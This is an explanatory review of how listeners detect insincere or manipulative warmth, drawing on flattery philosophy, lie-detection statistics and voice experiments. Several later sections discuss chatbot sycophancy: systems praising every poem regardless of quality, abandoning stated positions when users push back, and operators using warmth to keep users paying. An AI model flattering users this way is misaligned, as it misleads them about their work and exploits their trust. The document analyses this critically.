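# How people detect manipulative or insincere warmth in human and artificial speakers

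## What insincere warmth is and how its detection is measured

Insincere warmth is praise, friendliness or sympathy that expresses an attitude the speaker does not hold. People try to detect it by listening to how the speaker talks and considering what the speaker stands to gain. Psychologists have mostly studied it as part of lie detection, while philosophers have examined it in their work on flattery and manipulation. Both groups now also have talking software to study.

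Someone wearing a bikini for the first time asks a friend at the beach how it looks, and the friend replies, "It looks really beautiful on you." The friend might use exactly the same words if she thought it looked terrible but wanted to be kind. For a listening experiment, Fish, Rothermich and Pell (2017), in *The sound of (in)sincerity*, had speakers record the line both sincerely and insincerely. Because the wording is the same, any sign of insincerity in the reply must be in its prosody, meaning its pitch, loudness, speed, pauses and voice quality.

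### One sentence, several speakers

The friend who hates the bikini is telling a white lie for the other woman's sake. Her warmth is still insincere, since she does not hold the opinion she voices. But under the philosophical analysis of the vice in *Flattery* (Eylon and Heyd, 2008), she would not necessarily count as a flatterer, because someone who knowingly pays a false compliment may simply be tactful.

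A shop assistant who works on commission thinks a bikini looks terrible on a customer but praises it to make the sale. Her warmth is insincere and self-serving, which is what people usually mean by flattery. The commission is her ulterior motive, a gain she seeks by being warm but does not show. Psychologists use a broader term, ingratiation, for any behaviour meant to make oneself liked by someone who can give one something; flattery is its verbal form. According to Eylon and Heyd, flattery is to compliments what lying is to assertions.

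They also point out that flattery complicates any test of sincerity, because a flatterer can say something true and know that it is true. The compliment is still worthless as information, they argue, because the flatterer would have been just as willing to say something false if that had been more useful. They also describe a flatterer who isn't selling anything but wants a superior's attention and friendship, and whose admiration is partly real. So flattery and insincerity overlap a great deal but are not the same thing.

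Manipulative warmth steers the listener toward the speaker's ends (or, for a machine, its operator's ends) in a way the listener would object to if they saw it. Warmth can be both sincere and manipulative, as when the friend loves the bikini but says so now because she is about to ask to borrow a car. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists charm first among manipulative tactics. It also points out that charm offensives do not seem to involve trickery, which is a problem for philosophers who define manipulation as a kind of trickery.

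Not everyone accepts that sincere manipulation exists. The political theorist Nathaniel Klemp holds that manipulation always involves some insincerity, because the manipulator has a hidden ulterior motive. Cohen (2023) quotes and rejects this view in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*. In one of Cohen's examples, Dan, who feels lazy, tells John that a maths problem is too hard for him but that John will surely solve it quickly. John knows that he is vain about his ability and that Dan is playing on his vanity, but he takes the problem anyway. Klemp could reply that the car-borrower is insincere about her reasons for speaking, which seems fair. John's case is harder for Klemp to explain, since Dan's aim is not hidden from John. Even a listener who could judge sincerity perfectly would get limited protection from that ability, because she would correctly hear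 that the car-borrower means every word.

Some warmth is just habit. An employee at the same shop might tell every customer leaving the changing room that the bikini looks beautiful because her manager told her to on her first day. She has not looked, so she has no contrary opinion to conceal and is not lying in the way her colleague is. Most customers would not take her words as a report of what she thinks. Eylon and Heyd say something similar about mere politeness, which people do not hold to a norm of truth because it is conventional. A chatbot's friendly phrasing is closest to this case because training produced it. Whether the chatbot has any attitude that its words could misreport is a separate and much harder question.

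### Why catching a lie, or a machine, is a different task

A receipt can show whether a friend paid for lunch, but no record can show whether she really thinks your bikini looks beautiful, so lies about opinions need their own detection methods. *Assessing lying about opinions through extending the devil's advocate interview protocol* (Leal, Vrij and colleagues, 2026) describes an interview that asks people for every reason for the opinion they claim to hold, and then for every reason against it. People have usually thought more about their own side, so honest speakers should argue for it more eloquently and passionately than against it. The difference should be smaller for people faking the opinion. In an experiment with 171 people, who gave true or false opinions on topics such as covid vaccination, eloquence and passion differed as predicted. The method seems hard to apply to compliments,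 because they are short and come with few reasons, and asking for more would be rude.

To score listeners' answers, researchers need to know which expressions were sincere. *Expression Authenticity* (Zloteanu and Krumhuber, 2021), which is about faces, distinguishes two ways to decide this. Researchers can go by appearance, and count a smile as genuine if it shows a muscle pattern associated with real smiles. Or they can go by cause, and count it as genuine if the person was reacting to something that moved them. The bikini recordings rely on the second approach. "Insincere" there means that the speaker had just heard a scene in which the bikini looked awful and was supposed to protect her friend's feelings. The sincere version was also based on an imagined scene, since there was no real bikini. The line can blur even when the feeling is real. Zloteanu and Krumhuber mention people who are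 amused but deliberately laugh harder because others are present.

Detecting that a voice is artificial is also a different task from detecting insincerity. A synthetic voice is speech generated by software, and a voice clone is a synthetic voice that copies a particular person. Someone who has lost the ability to speak could type a compliment, have a clone of her old voice say it, and mean it completely, while a shop assistant on commission could give the same compliment insincerely in a human voice. A listener who took "artificial" to mean "insincere" would misjudge both speakers, even if she could spot every synthetic voice.

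A user usually knows when she is talking to a chatbot, but if it calls her poem wonderful, knowing that it is software does not tell her whether the poem is any good. Eylon and Heyd note that judging whether a person is competent to give praise takes a different ability from detecting the motive behind it. With a chatbot, the user has to wonder about both its competence and its operator's motives. Eylon and Heyd's argument about true flattery suggests asking whether the chatbot would have given a bad poem the same praise, a test that requires no view on machine minds. If it would have, the praise carries no information about the poem's quality. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean the tendency of a language model, the software behind a chatbot, to agree with or praise its user more than the facts or the case warrant.

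### Scoring a listener

The simplest measure is a rating. Fish and colleagues asked listeners how much the speaker meant each compliment, on a scale from −2 (insincere) to +2 (sincere). Cosme, Rosa and colleagues (2021), in *Pupil dilation reflects the authenticity of received nonverbal vocalizations*, used a seven-point scale from "genuine" to "posed" for recorded laughs and cries. Scales like these measure perceived authenticity, which is how genuine an expression seems to the person judging it, whether or not it is. If sincere clips get higher average ratings than insincere ones, listeners can detect some difference between them. But the difference in averages does not show how often a listener would be right about a single compliment.

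In a forced-choice test, the listener hears a clip and answers "sincere" or "insincere", and the researcher counts the correct answers. When half the clips are of each kind, guessing yields 50% on average. *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* (Zloteanu and Vuorre, 2024) gives 54% as the usual average for detecting lies.

Percent correct doesn't separate the ability to detect insincerity from the habit of assuming sincerity. A listener who calls every compliment sincere scores 50% on a test where half the clips are sincere, because she gets all of those right and all the others wrong. If 80% of the clips are sincere, she scores 80%, still without having heard any difference. Most people have this habit, called the truth bias, to some extent. Because of it, they tend to do better than chance on truths and worse than chance on lies.

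Signal detection theory, a standard tool for studying decisions under uncertainty, pulls ability and habit apart. It sorts answers into four bins. If the listener calls an insincere compliment insincere, that is a hit; if she lets it pass, a miss. If she calls a sincere compliment insincere, that is a false alarm; if she accepts it, a correct rejection. The underlying picture is that each compliment leaves her with some impression of insincerity. The impression is stronger on average when the compliment really is insincere, but it varies enough that the two sets of impressions overlap. Discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of those two sets in standard deviations. One computes it from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

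d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A d′ of zero means the listener cannot tell the two kinds apart, and a d′ of 0.4 means twice the sensitivity of a d′ of 0.2. The criterion measures her response bias separately, as how strong the impression has to be before she says "insincere".

The best place for a listener to set her criterion depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Cosme and colleagues note that a fake laugh may be harmless politeness while a fake cry can be a damaging deception, so it would make sense to be more suspicious of crying. Suspicion can also do harm. Eylon and Heyd describe powerful people who have been flattered so much that they can no longer accept any compliment at face value. In signal detection terms, their criterion is so low that they have almost no misses but many false alarms.

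The choice of measure seems to affect estimates of bias more than estimates of accuracy. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results* reanalyzed 14 lie-detection experiments with 2,349 people and 32,776 judgments. Percent correct and signal-detection sensitivity were almost perfectly correlated, but the two ways of estimating bias diverged. Percent-correct scores from older studies are therefore still good for comparing how well people detect lies, but claims about how trusting people are need more care.

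The choice of speakers also affects the results, because some people sound honest or dishonest whatever they say. In a test with only a few voices, one or two such speakers can shift the whole result. Zloteanu and Vuorre recommend statistical models that estimate the differences between speakers and between listeners together, instead of averaging over them as the traditional analysis does.

### A worked example

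Suppose a listener correctly identifies about 66% of sincere compliments and 66% of insincere ones. Cosme and colleagues cite similar accuracies of 63%, 67% and 72% for telling real laughter from acted laughter. The listener's hit rate is 0.66 and her false-alarm rate is 0.34. Her d′ is the difference between z(0.66), about 0.41, and z(0.34), about −0.41, which comes to about 0.8, and she has no bias toward either answer. An unbiased listener who scores 54% has a d′ of about 0.2, so a gap of twelve percentage points in accuracy corresponds here to a fourfold difference in discriminability.

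Laboratory tests nearly always contain equal numbers of truths and lies, a practice that *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research (2025)* describes as ubiquitous. Everyday praise may not be evenly split between sincere and insincere. For example, if one compliment in five were insincere, a listener who heard a hundred would hear 80 sincere compliments and 20 insincere ones.

| | Judged insincere | Judged sincere | Total |
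|---|---|---|---|
| Really insincere | 13.2 | 6.8 | 20 |
| Really sincere | 27.2 | 52.8 | 80 |
| Total | 40.4 | 59.6 | 100 |

She calls 40.4 of the 100 compliments insincere, and 13.2 of those are (0.132 / 0.404, or about a third). The other two thirds are sincere, even though she is far more accurate than the lie-detection average. She is right more often when she accepts a compliment, since about 89% of the ones she accepts are sincere, but 80% would have been sincere if she had accepted them all.

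Suppose a more trusting listener has the same d′ but raises her criterion until she catches only 40% of the insincere compliments. Her false-alarm rate drops to about 14%. She scores 63% on a half-and-half test, slightly worse than the unbiased listener. On the assumed everyday mix, however, she is right 77% of the time, against 66% for the unbiased listener. She also misses 12 of the 20 insincere compliments in that mix, which matters much more if one of them comes from a swindler than if they are all about bikinis.

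### Cues people use and cues that work

A d′ above zero shows that something in the recordings separates sincere from insincere speakers, but not what it is. Cue validity is how well a given cue actually separates them, which can differ greatly from how much listeners rely on it. For example, people in many countries believe that liars avoid eye contact, but in the research that Fish and colleagues review, this is not a valid sign of lying. One study they cite compared beliefs about such cues among students, professional lie detectors and prisoners, and found that only the prisoners' beliefs were notably accurate.

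Researchers must sort recordings by what the speakers really thought to learn which cues distinguish sincere from insincere speech, and by how sincere the speakers sounded to learn which cues listeners use. The two kinds of result are easy to confuse. Fish and colleagues took acoustic measurements of 109 compliments that listeners had rated fairly consistently, and grouped them by perceived sincerity, regardless of the attitude the speaker had meant to convey. Their measurements therefore describe what sounds sincere to listeners, which is all a human or synthetic speaker needs to know to seem sincere.

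Some cues come from the situation rather than the voice. A customer who knows that a shop assistant earns commission has a reason to doubt a compliment before she hears it. Persuasion knowledge is what people know about the tactics others use to influence them, and they apply it once they suspect a tactic. The validity of this cue is also uncertain, because many assistants on commission do like the clothes they praise.

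## Theories of how listeners could tell, and what they predict for machines

Psychologists and economists have proposed four main explanations of how people could tell whether a speaker means her warmth. Her body may reveal that she doesn't. Listeners may have evolved to check what others tell them. They may work out what she stands to gain. Or they may believe her until something makes them doubt. More than one explanation can be true at once, but they make different predictions about when flattery will go undetected, and those predictions differ more when the flatterer is software.

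### Feelings that show

Darwin thought that people can partly hold back an expression, but that the muscles least under the will's control tend to act anyway. *Nonverbal Leakage and Clues to Deception* (Ekman and Friesen, 1969) builds a theory of lying on this idea. A deceiver usually has to hide the signs of what she feels and also fake signs of something else, because a blank face would look odd. Ekman and Friesen call it leakage if the hidden feeling gets out, and a deception clue if the listener notices that something is off but not what the speaker is hiding. A flicker of disgust as the friend says "beautiful" would be leakage, while an oddly stiff smile might be only a deception clue.

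The same two psychologists later sorted smiles along these lines. In a felt smile, one muscle pulls up the corners of the lips and another, around the eye, raises the cheek and gathers the skin. A masking smile has the same lip movement, with traces of the disgust, fear or sadness it covers. In a phony smile, the person feels little and is trying to look pleased.

Ekman, Friesen and O'Sullivan (1988), in *Smiles When Lying*, compared felt and masking smiles in student nurses who were interviewed twice. Each nurse first watched a pleasant nature film and described her feelings honestly. She then watched amputations and burns while trying to convince the interviewer, who could not see the screen, that this film was pleasant too. To motivate the nurses, the researchers had told them they would need this skill in an emergency room. Ten of the 47 recruits confessed within a minute or two. Among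 the 31 who completed the task and gave usable recordings, felt smiles fell from 2.49 a minute in the honest interview to 1.57 in the deceptive one, while masking smiles rose from 0.80 to 1.18. Total smiling did not differ significantly, and the interviewer did no better than chance at guessing when the nurses were lying.

### What one smile is worth

The nurses' smiles therefore had some cue validity, even if the interviewer got nothing out of them. A standard way to express how much a cue is worth is the likelihood ratio:

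LR = P(cue | insincere) / P(cue | sincere)

By Bayes' rule, the odds of insincerity after the cue are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio above 1 should make the listener more suspicious, a ratio below 1 should make her less suspicious, and a ratio of 1 should not change her suspicion.

Dividing the nurses' smile rates when lying by their rates when honest gives a rough likelihood ratio for a smile seen at a random moment, about 1.5 (1.18/0.80) for a masking smile and about 0.63 (1.57/2.49) for a felt one. If one compliment in five is insincere, as in the earlier worked example, the odds of insincerity start at 1 to 4. Multiplying these odds by the ratio raises the probability of insincerity from 20% to about 27% after a masking smile and lowers it to about 14% after a felt one.

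Even these modest shifts probably overstate what someone at the beach could learn from her friend's face. Trained scorers spent about ten minutes on each minute of tape. The nurses were hiding horror, a much stronger feeling than dislike of a bikini. The honest interview also always came first, so the order of the interviews may explain some of the change.

The bigger problem for warmth is the phony smile, which people put on when they feel nothing much. Ekman and colleagues left it out of the study because their nurses always felt something strong, but a bored shop assistant smiling at a customer has little feeling to leak. Ekman and Friesen also confined their theory to lies with important stakes, which excludes most white lies. They thought deception was easiest when the target is not on guard and would rather not find out, which would make flattery one of the easiest lies to tell. One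 of their examples is telling an unattractive woman that she is beautiful when she has already deceived herself about her looks.

### Why an honest signal would survive

The economist Robert Frank argued that a face that gives away lies can benefit its owner, which could explain why evolution has not removed it. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) wrote that a blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but a reputation as a blusher is a great advantage where people need to trust each other. His book *Passions within Reason* (1988) applies the idea to emotions generally. In the summary by Collins (2012), *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, guilt can keep a person from cheating even when a cool calculation favours it. Someone whose affection visibly restrains them in the same way is a safer partner than someone who only calculates.

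This works only if the display is hard to produce without the feeling. Otherwise it is cheap talk, which *Signaling Games* (2007) defines as a signalling game in which the players' preferences do not depend directly on the signals. If cheats can easily fake a warm smile, they will smile as often as friends do, and the likelihood ratio of a smile will drift toward 1.

So the theory predicts that felt smiles are a better guide to good behaviour than posed ones. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, describe an experiment in which two people talked freely and then each chose whether to cooperate or to defect and earn more at the other's expense. Players who smiled more cooperated more, whether or not the smiles were felt, so the eye muscle apparently made little difference.

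Their work on anger raises a similar difficulty. In a bargaining game over a dollar, an actress demanded a share in a written message, accompanied by a short video of her face. An angry face got her better offers when she demanded an outrageous 70% but made no difference when she demanded a believable 50%, as expected if expressions make doubtful messages credible. But the researchers had trained the actress to make the face, so at least one person could fake it on demand and still get better offers.

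Zloteanu and Krumhuber go further and argue that research has found no strong support for "reliable muscles" that act only when the feeling is real. They do accept that people can't suppress a blush, even when they may want to. Frank's favourite example therefore still stands, although few compliments are accompanied by a blush.

### Listeners who check

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that listeners want true and relevant information, while speakers want to have some effect on their listeners, and the words most likely to produce it may be false. If speakers could exploit this freely, listening would stop being worthwhile. Since people communicate all the time, Sperber and his co-authors infer that the ability to check others' competence and honesty, which they call epistemic vigilance, evolved together with the ability to communicate. They compare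 it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide, but they also monitor where others are going, mostly without noticing, and pay more attention when somebody looks aggressive or absent-minded.

*Emotional Vigilance* (Dezecache and Mercier, 2024) extends the argument to displays of emotion. It treats these displays as signals that evolved to serve the sender's interests, whereas Ekman's tradition treats them as read-outs of feeling. Such signals can last only if receivers also benefit, so receivers must have some way to evaluate the signals and the people who send them.

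On this account, speakers stay roughly honest because of the consequences they face afterwards, so facial expressions need not be impossible to fake. According to Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, a speaker commits herself to a message when she is willing to suffer, directly or in reputation, if it turns out to be unreliable, and this commitment gives listeners a reason to accept the message. A shop assistant in a small town who praises a terrible bikini may lose a regular customer, but one at an airport will never see the customer again, so a vigilant listener should trust the airport assistant's praise less.

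Experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert seemed to show that people automatically believe whatever they hear, which would undermine vigilance theory. His participants read sentences about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When something distracted them during the "false" signal, they tended to remember the sentence as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna is. They point to later experiments by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, in which the automatic belief disappeared for statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father".

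The reply seems right about the Hopi words, but it also shows how hard vigilance theory is to test. The theory can explain both a customer who sees through a compliment (she was vigilant) and one who falls for it (perhaps checking was not worth the effort). It makes a risky prediction only when researchers decide in advance which compliments matter to the listener and then test whether she checks those more.

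### Asking what the speaker gains

The social psychologist Edward Jones gave motive the central role in his 1964 book *Ingratiation*. Jones's dilemma is that the more a speaker depends on the listener, the more useful flattery would be and the more suspicious it looks. An employee whose boss is about to decide on promotions has good reason to praise the boss's speech, but the boss knows this and can discount the praise. A visitor from another company would be believed more easily but has much less to gain by flattering the boss.

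A likelihood ratio makes the boss's problem easier to see. Here it is the chance that a speaker who disliked the speech would praise it, divided by the chance that a speaker who liked it would. If the visitor would praise 80% of speeches she liked and 20% of those she disliked, the ratio is 0.20/0.80, or 0.25, so her praise is good evidence that she liked this one. If the employee would praise 95% of speeches he liked and 90% of those he disliked, the ratio is about 0.95, and the boss learns almost nothing from his praise, even if the employee loved the speech. The flatterer can escape the dilemma by hiding how much he depends on the boss.

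Marian Friestad and Peter Wright described in 1994 how people come to apply such reasoning to selling. In their persuasion knowledge model, a customer who recognizes a compliment as a tactic takes it as an attempt to sell her something rather than a remark about how she looks. The model therefore predicts that listeners will respond differently to the same words in the same voice depending on what they know about the speaker's incentives. If customers trusted sales assistants on commission exactly as much as those on a fixed salary, despite knowing the difference, that would be evidence against motive inference. Flattery experiments test such predictions directly.

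The approach has two weak points. First, people need to know a tactic before they can recognize it, so a new one should work well for a while. Second, according to *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025), the mechanisms by which people evaluate an adviser's motives are still poorly understood.

### Believing until something triggers doubt

According to truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine set out in 2014, people normally believe others without considering whether they might be lying. Levine thinks this is sensible, because most people are honest most of the time and a few prolific liars tell a large share of the lies. People start to doubt only when something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive to lie, a shifty manner, a story that contradicts itself or the known facts, or a warning from someone else.

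Few of these triggers apply to compliments, which are short and uncheckable. The theory therefore predicts that listeners will not question whether most flattery is sincere. It also predicts that people will do badly when they have only a speaker's manner to go on. The usual 54% accuracy in lie detection fits that prediction, but it would also fit a leakage theory in which the leaks are small.

Sperber and colleagues raised an objection to Gilbert's version of default trust that also applies to Levine's. If people become critical only when circumstances call for it, they must already be vigilant enough to recognize those circumstances. A defender of Levine could answer that noticing an obvious trigger takes much less work than evaluating every statement. That is a fair answer, but it brings his theory quite close to the view that listeners always maintain some low-level vigilance.

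Some evidence suggests that people do not believe expressions of emotion by default. In six experiments on emotional posts and quotes about climate change, Andrews, Olson and Krupnikov found that people were generally sceptical of the feelings others expressed. However, findings about strangers' political posts may not apply to a friend's compliment. Levine could also argue that asking people whether an emotion is sincere is itself a trigger for suspicion.

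### When every poem is wonderful

Jones's employee praises nearly everything, and a system trained to sound warm can praise everything. Suppose a chatbot calls every poem wonderful. The likelihood ratio now compares "bad" with "good" instead of "insincere" with "sincere". The probability of praise is 1 in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and the praise should not change the poet's opinion of her poem.

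The same goes for tone of voice. If a synthetic voice uses one warm style for everything, a customer hears the same gentle pitch and pace whether the company is giving her a refund or talking her out of one. A listener used to human speakers may still treat the warm tone as she would a felt smile. If she does, with a ratio of 0.63, she lowers her estimate of insincerity from 20% to 14% when she should have left it at 20%.

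A nearly constant cue can be informative when it is absent. If the chatbot praises 99% of good poems and 95% of bad ones, praise has a ratio of 0.96 and is almost worthless as evidence. But a lukewarm reply is five times as likely for a bad poem (5% against 1%), so the author should take it seriously when she gets one.

The argument covers only cues that stay constant, and a chatbot that gushes over every poem might still say more specific things about the good ones. A designer could also make a system's tone follow its assessment, which would make the tone informative again. The ratio of 1 applies only within a single system. If manipulative operators tended to choose warmer voices than honest operators did, the warmth itself would be a reason for suspicion.

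The four theories lead to different expectations about what users will do.

| Theory | Prediction for a chatbot or synthetic voice | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | There is no feeling to leak, so tone does not help listeners tell deserved praise from undeserved | Listeners tell them apart by tone, although nobody designed the tone to vary |
| Vigilance | People discount praise from a system that loses nothing by being wrong, especially when a decision depends on it | They give it as much weight as praise from a person with a reputation to protect |
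| Motive inference | Suspicion depends on whether users have the operator's gain in mind | Telling users how the operator makes money changes nothing |
| Truth-default | Users accept praise until a contradiction, a warning or an obvious motive makes them doubt it | Users doubt it from the start without any prompting |

### Social rules for computers

All of these predictions assume that people treat software as some kind of speaker. Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford argued in the 1990s that they do. Their thesis, "computers are social actors", was that people apply social rules such as politeness to computers even though they know a computer is not a person. In one of their experiments, people who had worked with a computer rated it more favourably when they gave the rating on that same computer than when they gave it on a different one. They apparently inflated their ratings out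 of politeness.

Nass attributed this to a habit that cues such as language trigger without much thought. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, a theoretical paper on sycophancy, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) suggest that users may respond to a chatbot's flattery in the same way. They add that people like praise that supports a good opinion of themselves, and should like it whether it comes from a person or a program.

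Wariness of salespeople depends on a visible motive, so it may not carry over to chatbots even if other social rules do. Du and colleagues point out that human flattery usually occurs between people who know each other's roles, such as employee and supervisor or salesperson and customer. A chatbot can be an assistant, an expert and a confidant within one conversation, and it has no self-interest in the usual sense. Its user is also normally alone with it, so no onlooker can show skepticism. Jones's dilemma may therefore hardly apply to chatbots, because the company that depends on the user's goodwill never appears in the conversation.

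It is unclear how far the thesis still holds. Nass studied people who were new to talking computers. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may have learned rules that apply only to chatbots, a form of what Friestad and Wright call persuasion knowledge.

### Whether a machine can be insincere

The computers-as-social-actors thesis is about users, and it leaves open whether the machine has any attitudes that its words could express or misrepresent. If it has none, its warmth is neither sincere nor insincere. Du and colleagues take roughly this view. They describe human sycophancy as deliberate social manoeuvring, and AI sycophancy as a product of training and design choices that favour agreement over accuracy. They also cite studies in which language models state a position and then drop it when the user pushes back. A person who gives in like that usually still holds her first opinion, but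 it is hard to say which of the model's two answers, if either, was its opinion.

Someone could reply that insincerity, as defined, requires an attitude but not necessarily a feeling. Suppose a chatbot ranks a poem last of ten when an editor asks, but calls it wonderful when the author asks. If the low ranking reflects a stable evaluation that also guides what the system does elsewhere, its behaviour looks a lot like that of the friend at the beach. A sceptic would say that two different prompts just produced two different outputs. Experiments on listeners can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what happens inside the system and what should count as an attitude.

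Another response is to judge the people behind the system, as one would judge whoever sent the birthday card. But the operator has never read the poem, so it has no opinion to misreport and cannot be insincere about the poem either. It does have reasons for making the system warm. If the aim is to keep users paying in a way they would object to if they understood it, the warmth is manipulative, regardless of what attitudes, if any, the machine has.

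A listener can also ignore the speaker's mind and motives and ask only whether the praise is accurate, which is the likelihood ratio again. This is probably the most useful question for someone deciding whether to send her poem to a magazine. But it can give a different answer from the question about aims. An operator with good intentions might train a system on users' ratings and end up with one that flatters everybody. A less scrupulous operator might run a system that praises only good poems, but always just before asking the author to upgrade her subscription.

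Checking accuracy also works much better for praise than for sympathy. Praise assesses something that could be good or bad, but a chatbot that tells a user it is so sorry about her father claims only that it feels sorry, which brings back the question of whether it has any attitudes. A user who sets that question aside can still ask what the operator is trying to achieve with the sympathy, although she may learn very little about that from the conversation itself.

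## Listening experiments: what voices, laughs and smiles give away

If hidden feelings leak into speech, listeners should be able to tell sincere compliments from insincere ones that use the same words. Fish and colleagues tested this directly in the experiment with the bikini line. Researchers have run many more tests with lies, laughs and smiles, which are less like compliments but often come with better evidence of what the person felt.

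### Sixteen compliments

The bikini line was one of 16 compliments, each nine to eleven syllables long. The others were about other things friends tend to lie about, such as a hairdo, a dinner, some poems, a party and a new boyfriend. Four women with some acting experience recorded every compliment, both as if they loved the thing and as if they hated it. A fifth woman recorded the questions in two versions. In the confident version she was curious ("So, what do you think of the poems I wrote?"), and in the uncertain version she wanted reassurance ("Do you think the poems I wrote are lame?"). Combining the 16 compliments with four speakers, two attitudes and two kinds of question gave 256 question-and-answer pairs.

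Thirty young adults listened to all 256 pairs over headphones and rated how much the second woman meant her compliment. On average they could tell the difference, giving sincere compliments more positive ratings than negative ones and insincere compliments the reverse.

The effect was very consistent across listeners, but it is an effect on averages, and most single compliments left listeners divided or unsure. Fish and colleagues selected clips for acoustic analysis if at least 60% of listeners rated them on one side of the scale and fewer than 25% on the other. Only 109 of the 256 clips qualified. Even among these, the clips heard as sincere averaged just 0.81 and those heard as insincere averaged −0.92, on a scale from −2 to +2.

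Listeners also did worse when the first woman had asked for reassurance. Sincere compliments then sounded less sincere, and insincere ones more so. Fish and colleagues suggest that listeners thought the friend was being kind out of duty. That would explain why they doubted the sincere compliments, but it should have made them doubt the insincere ones more too. The result looks like a drop in listeners' ability to tell the two apart (discriminability, in signal detection terms) rather than a general increase in suspicion (a change in criterion).

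The speakers may simply have sounded different, because they recorded separate answers to the two questions. A woman comforting an anxious friend might use much the same soothing voice whether or not she likes the bikini. Among the 109 clearest clips, sincere-sounding compliments were faster than insincere-sounding ones by about 1.6 syllables a second after a confident question, but by only 0.8 after an uncertain one. This is only a hint, because the question had no statistically reliable effect on the acoustics. Playing the same recorded answer after both questions would test this explanation.

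### What a sincere compliment sounds like

Speed was the clearest difference between compliments that listeners heard as sincere and those they heard as insincere. After a confident question, sincere-sounding compliments were spoken at about 7.0 syllables a second and insincere-sounding ones at about 5.5. Sincere-sounding compliments also had a higher pitch on the opening words, "I think" or "I found", but the same average pitch after that. Insincere-sounding compliments were louder in the main part of the sentence, but only by about half a decibel, which is probably too little to notice on its own.

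Fish and colleagues then used five acoustic measures from each of the two parts of the sentence to sort the 109 clips. The resulting rule correctly classified 51 of the 58 sincere-sounding compliments (88%) and 44 of the 51 insincere-sounding ones (86%). It predicts listeners' impressions rather than detecting flattery itself. It would probably do worse on new recordings, because the researchers had set aside the clips that divided listeners and tested the rule on the same clips they had used to derive it.

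A more basic limitation is that the recordings were acted. Someone telling a white lie wants her friend to believe it, but an actor told that her character hates the bikini may let some of that dislike show because it is part of the scene. The researchers acknowledge that their speakers may have acted out a popular idea of how insincere people talk. Listeners who share that idea would do well on the test even if they were no good at catching real white lies.

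It is also unclear why the insincere-sounding compliments were slower. Guilt might slow a speaker down, and so might the mental effort of composing a lie, although these speakers didn't have to compose anything. The insincere-sounding compliments also started at a lower pitch, whereas earlier studies mostly found that lying raises pitch, possibly because serious lies make speakers tense in a way that complimenting a hairstyle does not.

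### Nurses with something to hide

Actors can't show whether a real hidden feeling changes the voice, so Scherer, Feldstein and colleagues (1985), in *Vocal Cues to Deception*, used recordings of the student nurses who had described a film of surgery and burns as pleasant. They played 123 students 18-second excerpts of 15 nurses, both lying and honestly describing a pleasant film. The students, who weren't told that some of the speakers were lying, rated each speaker on ten qualities such as "likable", "relaxed" and "honest".

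Each student heard either the original excerpts or one of five altered versions. Each alteration destroyed some cues and kept others, for instance by removing the higher frequencies, playing the speech backwards, or cutting it into quarter-second pieces and shuffling them. Nine of the ten ratings were so closely correlated that the researchers merged them into one score for how positive and competent the speaker sounded.

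| Version | Honest interview | Deceptive interview | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 1.88 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Shuffled pieces | 0.06 | −0.31 | 0.37 |
| Higher frequencies removed | −2.28 | −2.42 | 0.14 |
| Tones and silences only | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Frequencies inverted | −0.38 | −0.36 | −0.02 |
| Backwards | 1.14 | 1.43 | −0.29 |

In the original speech the nurses sounded clearly better when they were honest, but across all six versions the difference was small enough to be chance (p = .07). Shuffling destroys rhythm and intonation but leaves voice quality mostly intact, so Scherer and colleagues suspected that voice quality was the important cue. A single difference of 0.37 is weak evidence for that. They also report that only female judges told the two kinds of interview apart, but on this score the gap between the sexes was not significant.

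The nurses were also happier in the honest interview, because they had just watched a pleasant film. The students may therefore have heard disgust or distress rather than lying, and might have given the same low score to a nurse who honestly said that the surgery film was horrible. This might not matter much to someone wondering about a compliment, since she is trying to detect hidden dislike.

### Sounding sure and sounding honest

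In *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021) recorded made-up words and used software to vary their pitch, loudness and speed at random, instead of using honest and dishonest speakers. Twenty French speakers each heard 880 pairs of these words. In one session they picked the voice in each pair that sounded more dishonest, and in another, a week apart, the one that sounded more certain. By comparing the voices a listener picked with the ones she passed over, the researchers could reconstruct the pattern she was listening for, a technique called reverse correlation.

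The patterns for certainty and honesty were almost identical. A voice sounded both certain and honest if it was fast, started loud and ended on a falling pitch. Average pitch made no difference. This roughly fits the results for compliments, where faster speech also sounded more sincere. The sincere-sounding compliments also dropped further in pitch after the opening words, because they started higher than insincere-sounding ones and ended at the same level.

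Goupil and colleagues think the pattern comes from mental effort. Someone struggling to remember a fact or keep up a lie tends to slow down and lose the usual fall in pitch and loudness. If they are right, an honest friend will sound insincere when she can't decide whether she likes the bikini, and a shop assistant who says the same thing to customers all day won't.

The effort explanation predicts that the pattern should work across languages, and it did for the languages tested. English and Spanish speakers with no exposure to French rated the voices' certainty the same way as French speakers. Listeners also seem to pick up the pattern without trying. In a memory test that made no mention of tone, 40 people remembered made-up words slightly better if a computer had given them a doubtful or dishonest tone (d′ of 1.80, against 1.68 for a certain or honest one). Vigilance theory would predict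 something like this, since an unreliable speaker deserves closer attention.

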